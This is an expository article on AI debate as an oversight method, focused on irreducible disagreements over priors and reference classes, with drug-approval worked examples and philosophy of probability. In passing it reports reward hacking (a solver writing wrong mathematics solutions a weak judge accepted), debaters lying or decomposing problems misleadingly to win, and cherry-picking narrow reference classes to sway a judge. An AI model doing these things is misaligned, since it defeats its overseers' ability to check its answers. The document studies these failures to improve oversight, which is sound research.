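# Disagreements over Priors and Reference Classes in AI Debate

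## How AI debate works and where a prior enters it

AI debate is a method of overseeing and training AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks that people can no longer check unaided. A judge who could not find the error in a long technical answer alone may recognise it once a capable opponent points it out.

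That works best when there is an error to point to. Sometimes two debaters accept all the same evidence but give different answers because they started from different priors. A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence under discussion. People draw priors from past frequencies, from a preference for simple hypotheses or from ideas about what makes an explanation good, and they can disagree about any of these without misreading the evidence.

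### The debate game

In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said "the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. In the 2018 design, the debaters choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer. Many later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that researchers can count how often the judge picks the right answer.

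Training uses self-play, the technique behind the Go program AlphaZero, in which one model plays both sides and improves against itself. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not expose. After training, the system can state its answer without running a debate.

Debate depends on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a liar always faces an opponent able and motivated to expose the lie, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the hypothesis as an empirical matter, possibly true in some settings and false in others. It also matters to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will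 not sabotage its company's work. One of the four claims supporting that argument is that a system which does well at debate is mostly honest.

Irving and colleagues explain why refuting would be easier with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply until they reach a statement that the judge can assess and that neither debater expects to overturn. They do not list everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February. The full reason for the answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but one path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree.

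Counting primes shows exactly how this narrowing works. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some huge limit. She must also say how many fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep splitting the disputed part until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do a little addition and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Later theorists built recursive protocols on the same idea, with a "judgment oracle" standing in for the human.

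*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, makes the narrowing a rule of the debate. The debaters pick one contested objection, the next round concerns only that objection, and the judge decides the entire debate on the last and narrowest claim. A more recent proposal, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), keeps the narrowing but has the systems cooperate instead of compete. They reduce a complex disagreement to its cruxes, the claims that would settle it, so that a weak judge need verify only those. The paper reports an average gain of 12.9% in judge accuracy.

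All of these designs need some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and each could reveal a few pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. Irving and colleagues remark that a debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

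*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used quotations in place of pixels. Human debaters read a science fiction story that the judge could not see, and the software marked verbatim quotes so that the judge could trust them. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates, against 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 was the debater. Because the stories were fiction, judges knew almost nothing relevant beforehand, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Using fiction is sensible experimental design, but it removes the prior almost completely.

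Newer work on training is encouraging but has a similar limit, since it covers questions with a checkable answer, where a flawed solution contains a flaw that someone can find. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker, fixed judge. Without the critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

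In other cases, judges already have opinions before the debate. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that no reply would then help. For that reason, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges what they believed before showing them a debate. A prior can also enter through the debaters' own arguments, and explaining how requires a little probability.

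### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

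The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. These two probabilities are called likelihoods. The left side is the posterior odds, which convert back into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

The rule does not specify where the prior comes from. A common choice is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in some class of cases, called the reference class. AI forecasters already reason this way. In an example from *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting system had to predict whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve zilurgisertib, a drug for a rare bone disease. The agency later approved it. The system started from about 85%, the share of drugs that the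 agency had approved on decision day so far in 2026. It lowered this estimate sharply because the main trial had missed its primary endpoint, raised it partway back because the disease was so rare and severe, and arrived at about 57%. The odds of approval fell from roughly 5.7 to 1.3, as if the details of the case had a combined Bayes factor of a little under a quarter.

Someone who started from all drugs entering clinical trials would have had a far lower prior. They would also have had more evidence left to count, because the 85% already reflects that a drug reaching decision day has come through its trials. A base rate can be combined with a Bayes factor only if the evidence behind the Bayes factor was not already used to select the reference class.

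A forecaster is calibrated if events they give probability *p* happen in about a fraction *p* of cases. For example, regulators approve about 30 of every 100 drugs to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of approval. A forecaster who gives every candidate the overall approval rate is also calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which drugs will succeed. A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real probability. The standard example is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Someone who believes *p* but reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) and is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Michael and colleagues scored their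 judges with a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

### Two debaters and one drug

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over whether regulators will approve a drug candidate that has just finished a trial. All the numbers in this example are invented. Alice argues that regulators will not approve it, and Bob argues that they will. Both accept the trial data and agree that such results are four times as probable for a drug that regulators later approve as for one they do not. Alice starts from the 10% approval rate for all candidates. Bob starts from the 50% approval rate for candidates with the same mechanism (way of acting on the body).

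| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | all candidates | candidates with this mechanism |
| Prior | 10% | 50% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 |
| Bayes factor | 4 | 4 |
| Posterior odds | 4 to 9 | 4 to 1 |
| Posterior | 31% | 80% |

Alice and Bob both do the arithmetic correctly but reach opposite conclusions. With a Bayes factor of 4, approval is more likely than not whenever the prior is above 20%, so a judge will side with Bob if their own prior is above 20% and with Alice if it is below.

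Real approval rates vary enough to allow this. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimate that about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval, and *Six decades of evidence* reports failure rates of roughly 80% to 91% since the 1960s, so Alice's figure is realistic. Bob's is generous. Minikel and colleagues found that drug mechanisms with support from human genetics succeed 2.6 times as often as those without, which would put their success rate at about 25%. That is still above 20%, and with the same Bayes factor it leads to 57%. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found rates from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious disease. Using the same database, they calculated an overall rate of 13.8% when they followed each programme from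 start to finish and 6.9% when they multiplied together the success rates of separate phases.

Suppose the judge tries to narrow the dispute. Alice agrees with every line Bob quotes from the trial report, and rerunning the analysis of the trial gives the same Bayes factor of 4. They also accept each other's approval figures, Alice's for all drug candidates and Bob's for candidates with this mechanism. They still disagree about whether this drug should count first as a drug candidate or as a candidate with this mechanism. This is the reference class problem, and no document in front of the judge contains the answer.

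More quoting will not help, because any evidence whose strength Alice and Bob agree on multiplies their odds by the same factor. Bob's prior odds are nine times Alice's, and after the trial multiplies both by 4, his posterior odds are still nine times hers. In percentage points, the gap between them has grown from 40 to 49. Strong enough new evidence could bring them to the same verdict. For example, a combined Bayes factor of 36 would take Alice to 80% and Bob to 97%, but that would require another trial, and the debate has only this one. A proper scoring rule would elicit honest reports of 31% and 80% from the two debaters, but it would not narrow the gap.

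Irving and colleagues considered arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated it. They also suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary, which they expected to work perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition. Bayes' rule has this form when written in logarithms, because the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log Bayes factor for each piece of evidence, given the evidence before it. Bob can challenge any Bayes factor, and the judge can check the study behind it. But if Bob challenges Alice's prior, each of them can cite a true statistic in support of their own.

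Barnes and colleagues met a similar problem. They dropped a physics question about slinkies because their debaters had videos of the behaviour but no explanation for it, and they did not expect debate to work when a debater can offer only empirical evidence. A bare approval rate is evidence of that kind. Barnes and colleagues also noticed that dishonest debaters often won by breaking a problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true. Alice and Bob have broken their problem down in two different ways, all their claims are true, and nothing said so far shows that either way is wrong. The 2018 rules still require the judge to name a winner, and training will reward that debater. It is an open question whether debate can settle such a dispute or can only show the judge that the answer depends on choosing between 10% and 50%.

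## What makes a disagreement over priors irreducible

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute between debaters who start from different priors. For example, if Alice took her 10% prior from an old table, Bob need only produce the current one. The hard cases depend on an irreducible crux, which must meet three conditions. The debaters must still disagree about it after each has seen all the other's evidence. It must not break into smaller claims that the judge could check and that would together decide it. And no data that anyone could obtain before the judge has to rule would settle it.

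Alice and Bob's disagreement over the drug passes the tests for irreducibility. They have exchanged all their figures, the judge can verify every figure without learning which reference class to start from, and another trial would take years. The test about new data depends on how long the judge can wait, though. Regulators will eventually rule on the drug, which will answer the question even if it does not show which starting point was better. So whether a crux is irreducible depends on the judge, the deadline and the budget, and the same question may be easy to answer three years later.

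Several other kinds of disagreement look much like a disagreement over priors to a judge. If Bob is confident because he has read an unpublished safety report, the disagreement comes from hidden evidence and may end once he produces the report. If Alice thinks the trial results favour approval by a factor of 4 and Bob thinks a factor of 10, they disagree about likelihoods, and the judge can look up how often such results occurred among drugs that won approval and among drugs that did not. If Alice means approval this year and Bob means approval ever, the wording is ambiguous and both may be right. If both put the probability of approval at 40% but only Bob would fund the drug, because Alice minds wasted money more than a missed treatment, they disagree about values.

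Disagreements about likelihoods are the hardest of these to separate from disagreements about priors. Some unapproved drugs do not work, and others work but their makers drop them for commercial reasons. Suppose the probability of good trial results is 60% for a drug that wins approval, 60% for a working drug that its maker drops, and 10% for a drug that does not work. If makers dropped one in ten of the unapproved drugs, the probability of good results among unapproved drugs is 15% and the Bayes factor is 4. If they dropped four in ten, the probability is 30% and the Bayes factor is 2. Two debaters could agree on how each kind of drug performs in trials and still quote different Bayes factors, because they hold different priors about why drugs go unapproved.

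### What more evidence does to the gap

The trial left Bob's odds nine times Alice's, and the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule shows that any further evidence will too, as long as they agree on the likelihoods. Write $O_A$ and $O_B$ for their prior odds and $K_1, \dots, K_n$ for the Bayes factors of successive pieces of evidence, each worked out given the evidence before it. Their posterior log-odds are

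$$\log O_A + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log K_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log O_B + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log K_i$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the sums and leaves $\log O_B - \log O_A$. In the drug example this difference is log 9, or about 2.2 in natural logarithms, however strong the evidence is and whichever side it favours. The difference between the two probabilities does change with the evidence, as the table shows.

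| Total Bayes factor for approval | Alice | Bob | Gap in percentage points | Bob's odds ÷ Alice's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 40 | 9 |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 50 | 9 |
| 4 | 31% | 80% | 49 | 9 |
| 36 | 80% | 97% | 17 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.8 | 9 |

With a Bayes factor of 1,000, the gap no longer matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the drug will probably win approval. But Alice still thinks failure is about nine times as likely as Bob does (0.9% against 0.1%), and an insurer covering that risk would care who was right.

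The judge can use the same arithmetic to work out when a contested prior can change the verdict. Bob thinks approval is more likely than not once the total Bayes factor exceeds 1, and Alice once it exceeds 9, so they give opposite answers only when it is between those values. The ratio of the two thresholds equals the ratio of their prior odds. A judge can ignore even a bitter dispute about priors when the total Bayes factor is well outside this range.

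### Merging of opinions

Bayesians have a standard answer to the complaint that priors are subjective, which is that enough shared evidence washes them out. The best-known theorem behind it is due to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962). Two people watch the same endless sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule, one starting from probability distribution *P* and the other from *Q*. After *n* observations, measure their disagreement by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event *A* in the whole future of the sequence:

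$$d_n = \sup_A \, \lvert P(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \rvert$$

The theorem says that if *Q* gives probability zero to every event that *P* gives probability zero, then $d_n$ shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to *Q*. For both parties to be certain of merging, neither may rule out anything that the other allows. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states this condition as agreement on which events have probability zero. Agreement theorems cover the reverse case, in which people share a prior but have different information.

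This is consistent with the constant gap, as an example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, helps to show. A sceptic and an optimist watch flips of a coin whose bias they do not know. The sceptic expects heads about 11% of the time and the optimist about 89%, and each spreads some probability over every possible bias. For any two particular biases, the gap between their odds stays fixed, as Alice and Bob's does. The sceptic's odds for a bias of 0.3 over 0.6 are always about 6,400 times the optimist's, however many flips they see. But after many flips both put nearly all their probability on a narrow band of biases, and within that band their priors hardly conflict. For a bias of 0.64 over 0.65, the sceptic's odds are only about 1.4 times the optimist's.

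If either party rules something out, merging can fail completely. In an example from QuantEcon, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it is 75%. No flip changes either person's mind, so their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 45 percentage points. Someone who spreads their prior evenly over biases below one half will never learn that a coin favours heads, however open-minded the other observer is. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, in *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), prove that a condition forbidding this kind of exclusion is "essentially a necessary condition for merging".

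Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees merging only in the limit. For any total Bayes factor a judge can collect in a given time, some prior above zero is small enough to keep the posterior low. Merging can be slow even in a favourable case like the coin. QuantEcon simulated 80 sequences with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior. The average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000. It fell most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, which the optimist had thought nearly impossible. For a coin with a fixed bias of 0.65, a different theorem guarantees merging, and the disagreement after *n* flips is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many flips.

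Regulators decide on a drug candidate only once, after the debate has ended, which provides nothing like the evidence from 2,000 flips. The theorem also covers only forecasts of what people will observe. If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, every Bayes factor between them is 1, and people who disagree about which is true can make identical forecasts indefinitely.

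### Uniqueness and permissivism

If evidence will not bring Alice and Bob together in time, one of them may have been wrong to start with the prior they did. Philosophers disagree about whether one of them must have been. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence fixes one rational credence (degree of confidence) in any claim, while permissivism is the view that it sometimes allows several. Titelbaum and Kopec note that on Richard Feldman's version of uniqueness, evidence justifies *at most* one attitude to a claim, while on Roger White's there *is* one rational attitude. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, separate permissivism about credences from permissivism about the coarser attitudes of belief, disbelief and suspended judgment.

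Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism against the main arguments for uniqueness. One of them, which Schoenfield attributes to White and to Ernest Sosa, concerns where evidence points:

1. It is rational to believe only what one's total evidence supports.
2. Evidence that supports a claim counts equally against its negation, so it cannot support both.
3. Therefore two people with the same evidence cannot rationally believe opposite things.

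Schoenfield replies that the argument treats support as a relation between evidence and a claim alone. Schoenfield holds that support also depends on a person's epistemic standards, meaning their way of getting from evidence to beliefs. For a Bayesian, these are the person's prior and conditional probabilities. No single set of standards supports both a claim and its negation, but one reasonable set may support the claim while another supports its negation. The drug example fits this well, since Alice and Bob agree about which conclusion the trial favors and how strongly, but not about what to believe after seeing it.

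White's other argument is about arbitrariness and uses two imaginary pills. One makes a person believe a claim, and the other makes them believe its negation.

1. If the evidence permits either belief, a randomly chosen pill and a careful look at the evidence both lead to a rational belief.
2. In that case the pill is as good a route to the truth as the evidence.
3. But it plainly is not.
4. So the evidence does not permit either belief.

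Schoenfield denies the second step. People think their own standards are likely to lead them to the truth; otherwise they would not hold those standards. A pill that changed only their belief might leave them believing something their standards reject, and one that also changed their standards would give them standards they now trust less. Either way, they have reason to prefer looking at the evidence to taking the pill.

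This answer is good for Alice but less useful to the judge. Schoenfield accepts that the pill and the evidence might look equally good from a neutral standpoint, and a judge with no view on reference classes is close to that standpoint. Alice's trust in her own standards gives such a judge no reason to trust them too.

Permissivists point to cases where people disagree and no one seems irrational, as when palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs or jurors disagree about a verdict. Schoenfield adds that uniqueness requires implausible precision. If uniqueness holds for credences, a person's evidence determines exactly one correct credence that more than 300 elephants exist. If it holds for beliefs, there is an exact number of observed black ravens, say 28, at which it becomes rational to conclude that all ravens are black. General principles such as preferring the best explanation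 do not produce numbers like these. Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would, but Schoenfield judges that the project failed. Defenders of uniqueness can accept a great many unexplained facts about correct credences, but having to do so is a weakness in their view.

Thomas Kelly offers another route to permissivism in "Evidence Can Be Permissive", which he describes in *Online Papers* as a reply to White. The article takes up William James's remark that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* reconstructs the idea with an election example, in which two people have the same evidence favouring the Democrat. The one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, the one who cares more about avoiding errors has 0.6, and each is reasonable given their goals. Kelly finds this plausible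 but doesn't fully endorse it.

Horowitz argues that different epistemic goals cannot explain different credences unless one gives up proper scoring rules. The rule a person uses to score accuracy can represent how much they value truth or fear error. But as long as the rule is proper, someone with a credence of 0.7 who switches from the Brier score to the logarithmic score still expects 0.7 to score best. On the usual Bayesian picture, the gap between one person's 0.7 and another's 0.6 must therefore still come from a difference in priors.

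Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, discusses a newer objection, from Ginger Schultheis, about people whose credences are near the edge of the permitted range. Roughly, someone unsure exactly where the range ends would do better to move toward the middle, where their credence is safely rational, so credences near the edge are never a good choice. Bradley thinks permissivists can block this argument and that the issue depends on whether people should be certain that their own credences are rational.

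Permissivists sometimes claim the default position because, as *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* describes, uniqueness is a claim about all cases and a single permissive case refutes it. That logic is sound, but it does little to defend Alice and Bob. Evidence that permitted any credence between 30% and 33% would refute uniqueness, yet at least one of them would still hold an impermissible credence. To defend them both, a permissivist has to show that the permitted range in this case stretches from 31% to 80%. Permissivists also don't defend every prior. Horowitz notes that many accept that someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a credence of 0.5.

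Uniqueness would not solve the judge's problem either. It implies that at least one of Alice and Bob has made a mistake, but this helps a debate only if somebody can show the judge where the mistake is. Gideon Rosen, whom Schoenfield quotes, says that if people are unreasonable "it should be possible to locate their mistake". Debate needs something like this to be true, and uniqueness does not guarantee it. In the talk *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that on some views the dispute between uniqueness and permissivism is close to merely verbal. In practice, debate depends on whether the judge can find the error, so a crux may be irreducible whether uniqueness or permissivism is true.

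### The principle of indifference

The oldest proposal for finding such mistakes is the principle of indifference, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made the basis of probability. The principle is to assign equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. This works for dice, whose faces are alike. It also seems to provide a prior that nobody could call biased.

Assigning equal probability to each possibility gives different results depending on how the possibilities are divided. If the drug's future is divided into approval and failure, approval has a probability of 50%. If failure is split into rejection and withdrawal, approval drops to a third. Using the finest division doesn't solve the problem for continuous quantities, because they have no finest division. Joseph Bertrand illustrated this in 1889 by asking how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than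 a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

- Pick the two ends of the chord at random on the edge. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side if the other end lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the edge, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles. It is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out, so the answer is 1/2.
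- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls in an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, whether the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer is 1/2. The problem does not mention the circle's size or position, so he reasoned that the solution should not depend on them, and only 1/2 meets that requirement. His approach improves on bare indifference, but it relies on a judgment about which changes leave the problem the same, and outside geometry people often disagree about that. Alice treats the drug as a random pick from all candidates, while Bob treats it as a random pick from those with its mechanism, and both could say they are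 applying the principle.

### Reasons for a prior

Suppose Alice asks Bob why she should start from his reference class. He can answer only with evidence or by appealing to another prior. Debate can deal with evidence. Bob might show that, for past drugs, forecasts based on mechanism scored better than forecasts based on the overall rate, and the judge can check his calculations. But Alice may accept the scores and still doubt that they apply to a mechanism as new as this one. If Bob has no data on that, he has to say how similar he expects new mechanisms to be to old ones, which is another prior.

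The judge can include the choice of class in the calculation by giving a weight *w* to Bob's class and the rest to Alice's. The prior becomes 0.1(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, and with the agreed Bayes factor of 4, approval is more likely than not if *w* is above one quarter. This helps, because the judge now has a much simpler question to answer. But *w* is itself a prior, so someone can ask for a reason for it too.

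The regress may stop early and harmlessly, at an assumption that both debaters and the judge accept. If it reaches an assumption they do not share, that assumption is the irreducible crux. Schoenfield thinks that nobody, permissivist or not, can justify their way of weighing evidence without relying on it, and that demanding such a justification leads to widespread scepticism. That seems right, and it means a judge should not penalise a debater for eventually running out of reasons, since the opponent will too.

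### Whether hidden evidence explains the gap

Disagreements over priors may rarely be irreducible in practice, because people's priors come from things they have learned and not yet mentioned. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes a similar point about jurors, who hear the same testimony but each bring a lifetime of different experience that may bear on what it is rational to believe about the suspect. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since a prior is often the result of updating on earlier evidence. If Bob once shared Alice's odds of 1 to 9 and has since seen evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 that she has not, that evidence accounts for their entire gap, and he should share it.

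Schoenfield offers two replies. First, palaeontologists get their relevant evidence from books and papers, which they can easily share, and they still disagree. Second, if small differences in experience could explain such disputes, it would be hard to say who is better informed about anything. For example, having visited more grocery stores in Ohio might give a philosopher who knew little about dinosaurs more relevant evidence than a palaeontologist has.

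These replies show that hidden evidence does not explain every apparent dispute over priors, but a few examples cannot establish whether it explains most of them. Goldman's point is strong for jurors and drug experts, whose hunches come from cases they half remember. So it makes sense for a judge to ask both debaters what their priors are based on before treating a crux as irreducible.

In AI debate, the larger difference in experience is probably between the debaters and the judge. Two copies of one model trained on the same data have no separate experience to appeal to, whether or not they share a prior. But a model trained on thousands of reports on failed drugs may have a well-founded sense of how this one will fare without being able to trace that sense to any report it could quote. This is hidden evidence in Goldman's sense. A disagreement that rests on it still passes all three tests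 for a judge who has only an afternoon, because the debater cannot hand the evidence over, the judge cannot check it piece by piece, and no new data will arrive in time. The judge hears only "50%" and cannot tell from that whether the debater made the number up.

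## Disputes over which reference class to use

Alice and Bob's dispute illustrates a difficulty that the logician John Venn described in 1876. Any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and an outcome can have a different frequency in each. Venn's example was John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), and the chance that he would live to sixty-one. The estimate depends on whether one uses the records of fifty-year-old Englishmen or those of consumptives. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

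Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every interpretation of probability that offers real guidance has its own version of the problem, not just frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. The classical interpretation divides probability equally among possibilities, and Bertrand's chords show that the result depends on how one divides them. On the logical interpretation, probability is the support that evidence gives a claim, which depends on how one describes the evidence. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which features of the set-up count.

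Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can escape the reference class problem by allowing any coherent set of beliefs. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why anyone should be guided by such probabilities. A subjectivist who adds that beliefs should match known frequencies must say which frequencies, and so faces the reference class problem again. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence does not help, because it leaves open which objective considerations should constrain credences.

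Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if conditional probability is the basic notion. John Smith then has one probability of reaching sixty-one given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman and another given that he is consumptive, and the two do not conflict. Alice and Bob already accept each other's approval figures. But Hájek concedes that people still have to decide which conditional probability to act on, and Alice and Bob disagree about that.

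### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, because a wider class leaves out information. For example, if a drug candidate's mechanism is known and success rates differ by mechanism, the rate for all candidates doesn't reflect what is known about this one.

The rule favours Bob over Alice if his statistics are reliable, because every candidate with this mechanism is also a drug candidate. Suppose his 50% comes from 40 approvals among 80 earlier candidates. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate then runs from about 39% to 61%. The whole interval is above 20%, the prior at which the judge's verdict changes, so Bob should win. If his 50% comes from 4 approvals among 8 candidates, the interval runs from about 16% to 84%, and the judge cannot tell whether the rate is above or below 20%.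 The rule does not specify how many candidates are enough.

The case is harder if Alice finds a class that only partly overlaps Bob's. Suppose the drug's maker has never won an approval, and only 12 of 100 candidates from such companies have succeeded. Some candidates with Bob's mechanism come from experienced companies, and most candidates from inexperienced companies have other mechanisms, so neither class contains the other. The narrowest class that reflects both facts is candidates with this mechanism from inexperienced companies. If this drug is the only one, there is no data for applying the rule. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the reference class problem for a single case by this kind of overlap between classes with different rates.

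A variant of a well-known puzzle about gatecrashers shows how an estimate can depend on the reference class. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians, and nobody has data on other people like him.

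These particular numbers show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so someone must be in both groups, and only Alfred can be. If 11 people had paid, the puzzle would work as intended. A debater who noticed the overlap could replace this reference-class dispute with a sum that any judge can check, so it is worth looking for such constraints before declaring a crux irreducible.

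Debaters can also exploit the narrowest-class rule. If the record lists ten features of a drug, one can form 1,024 classes containing it by choosing which features must match. A debater can search these for a small class with a convenient rate and present it as the more specific one. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter standard, under which a proper reference class cannot be divided into parts with different rates. As Roth and Tolbert point out, nobody can verify this with finite data, because it concerns every possible division.

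### How two models can correct each other

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) makes the best argument that reference-class disputes can be settled. It compares two models that each give a probability for every case in a population, rather than two numbers for one drug. Data can show that a model's predictions for a large class of drugs were too high on average, even though they cannot show whether 50% was right for a single drug.

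Their procedure needs two settings. The tolerance ε is how far apart two predictions may be before they count as a disagreement, and α is the fraction of cases on which the parties will put up with disagreement. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Find all the cases on which the models' predictions differ by more than ε. If these make up less than a fraction α of the population, stop.
2. Split them into the cases where the first model's prediction is higher and the cases where the second's is. This keeps differences in opposite directions from cancelling out. At least one of the two classes contains a fraction α/2 of the population or more.
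3. Measure how often the outcome occurred in each class. The models' average predictions for a class are more than ε apart, so the measured rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them.
4. Choose the model and class with the largest error, counting both the size of the class and the square of the gap. Shift all of that model's predictions in the class by the gap, so that their average is correct.
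5. Go back to the first step with the corrected model.

The debaters do not have to agree on a reference class in advance, because the class consists of the cases on which they made conflicting predictions, so neither can object that the other chose it for convenience.

Every correction reduces the model's Brier score, its average squared error. Let μ be the class's share of the population and Δ the measured rate minus the model's average prediction. For a case with prediction *f* and outcome *y*, adding Δ to the prediction reduces the squared error by

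$$(f-y)^2 - (f+\Delta-y)^2 = 2\Delta(y-f) - \Delta^2$$

For some cases this reduction is negative, meaning the correction made the prediction worse. But the average of *y* − *f* over the class is Δ by definition, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ², or Δ². Predictions outside the class do not change, so the score for the whole population falls by μΔ².

This also explains why the process ends. Each correction involves a class with μ of at least α/2 or a correspondingly larger gap, and Roth and colleagues show that μΔ² is always at least αε²/8. They round the corrections to a fixed grid, which can reduce the guaranteed improvement to αε²/16. A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so if the models start with scores *B*₁ and *B*₂, the number of rounds is at most

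$$(B_1 + B_2) \times \frac{16}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice and Bob each have a model of drug approval, and the judge obtains records of 2,000 candidates that neither model was built on. Regulators approved 200 of them. Alice's model predicts a 10% chance of approval for every candidate. Bob's predicts 50% for 150 candidates whose mechanisms have good records, 25% for another 150 and 6% for the remaining 1,700. The debaters set ε at 10 percentage points and α at 5%.

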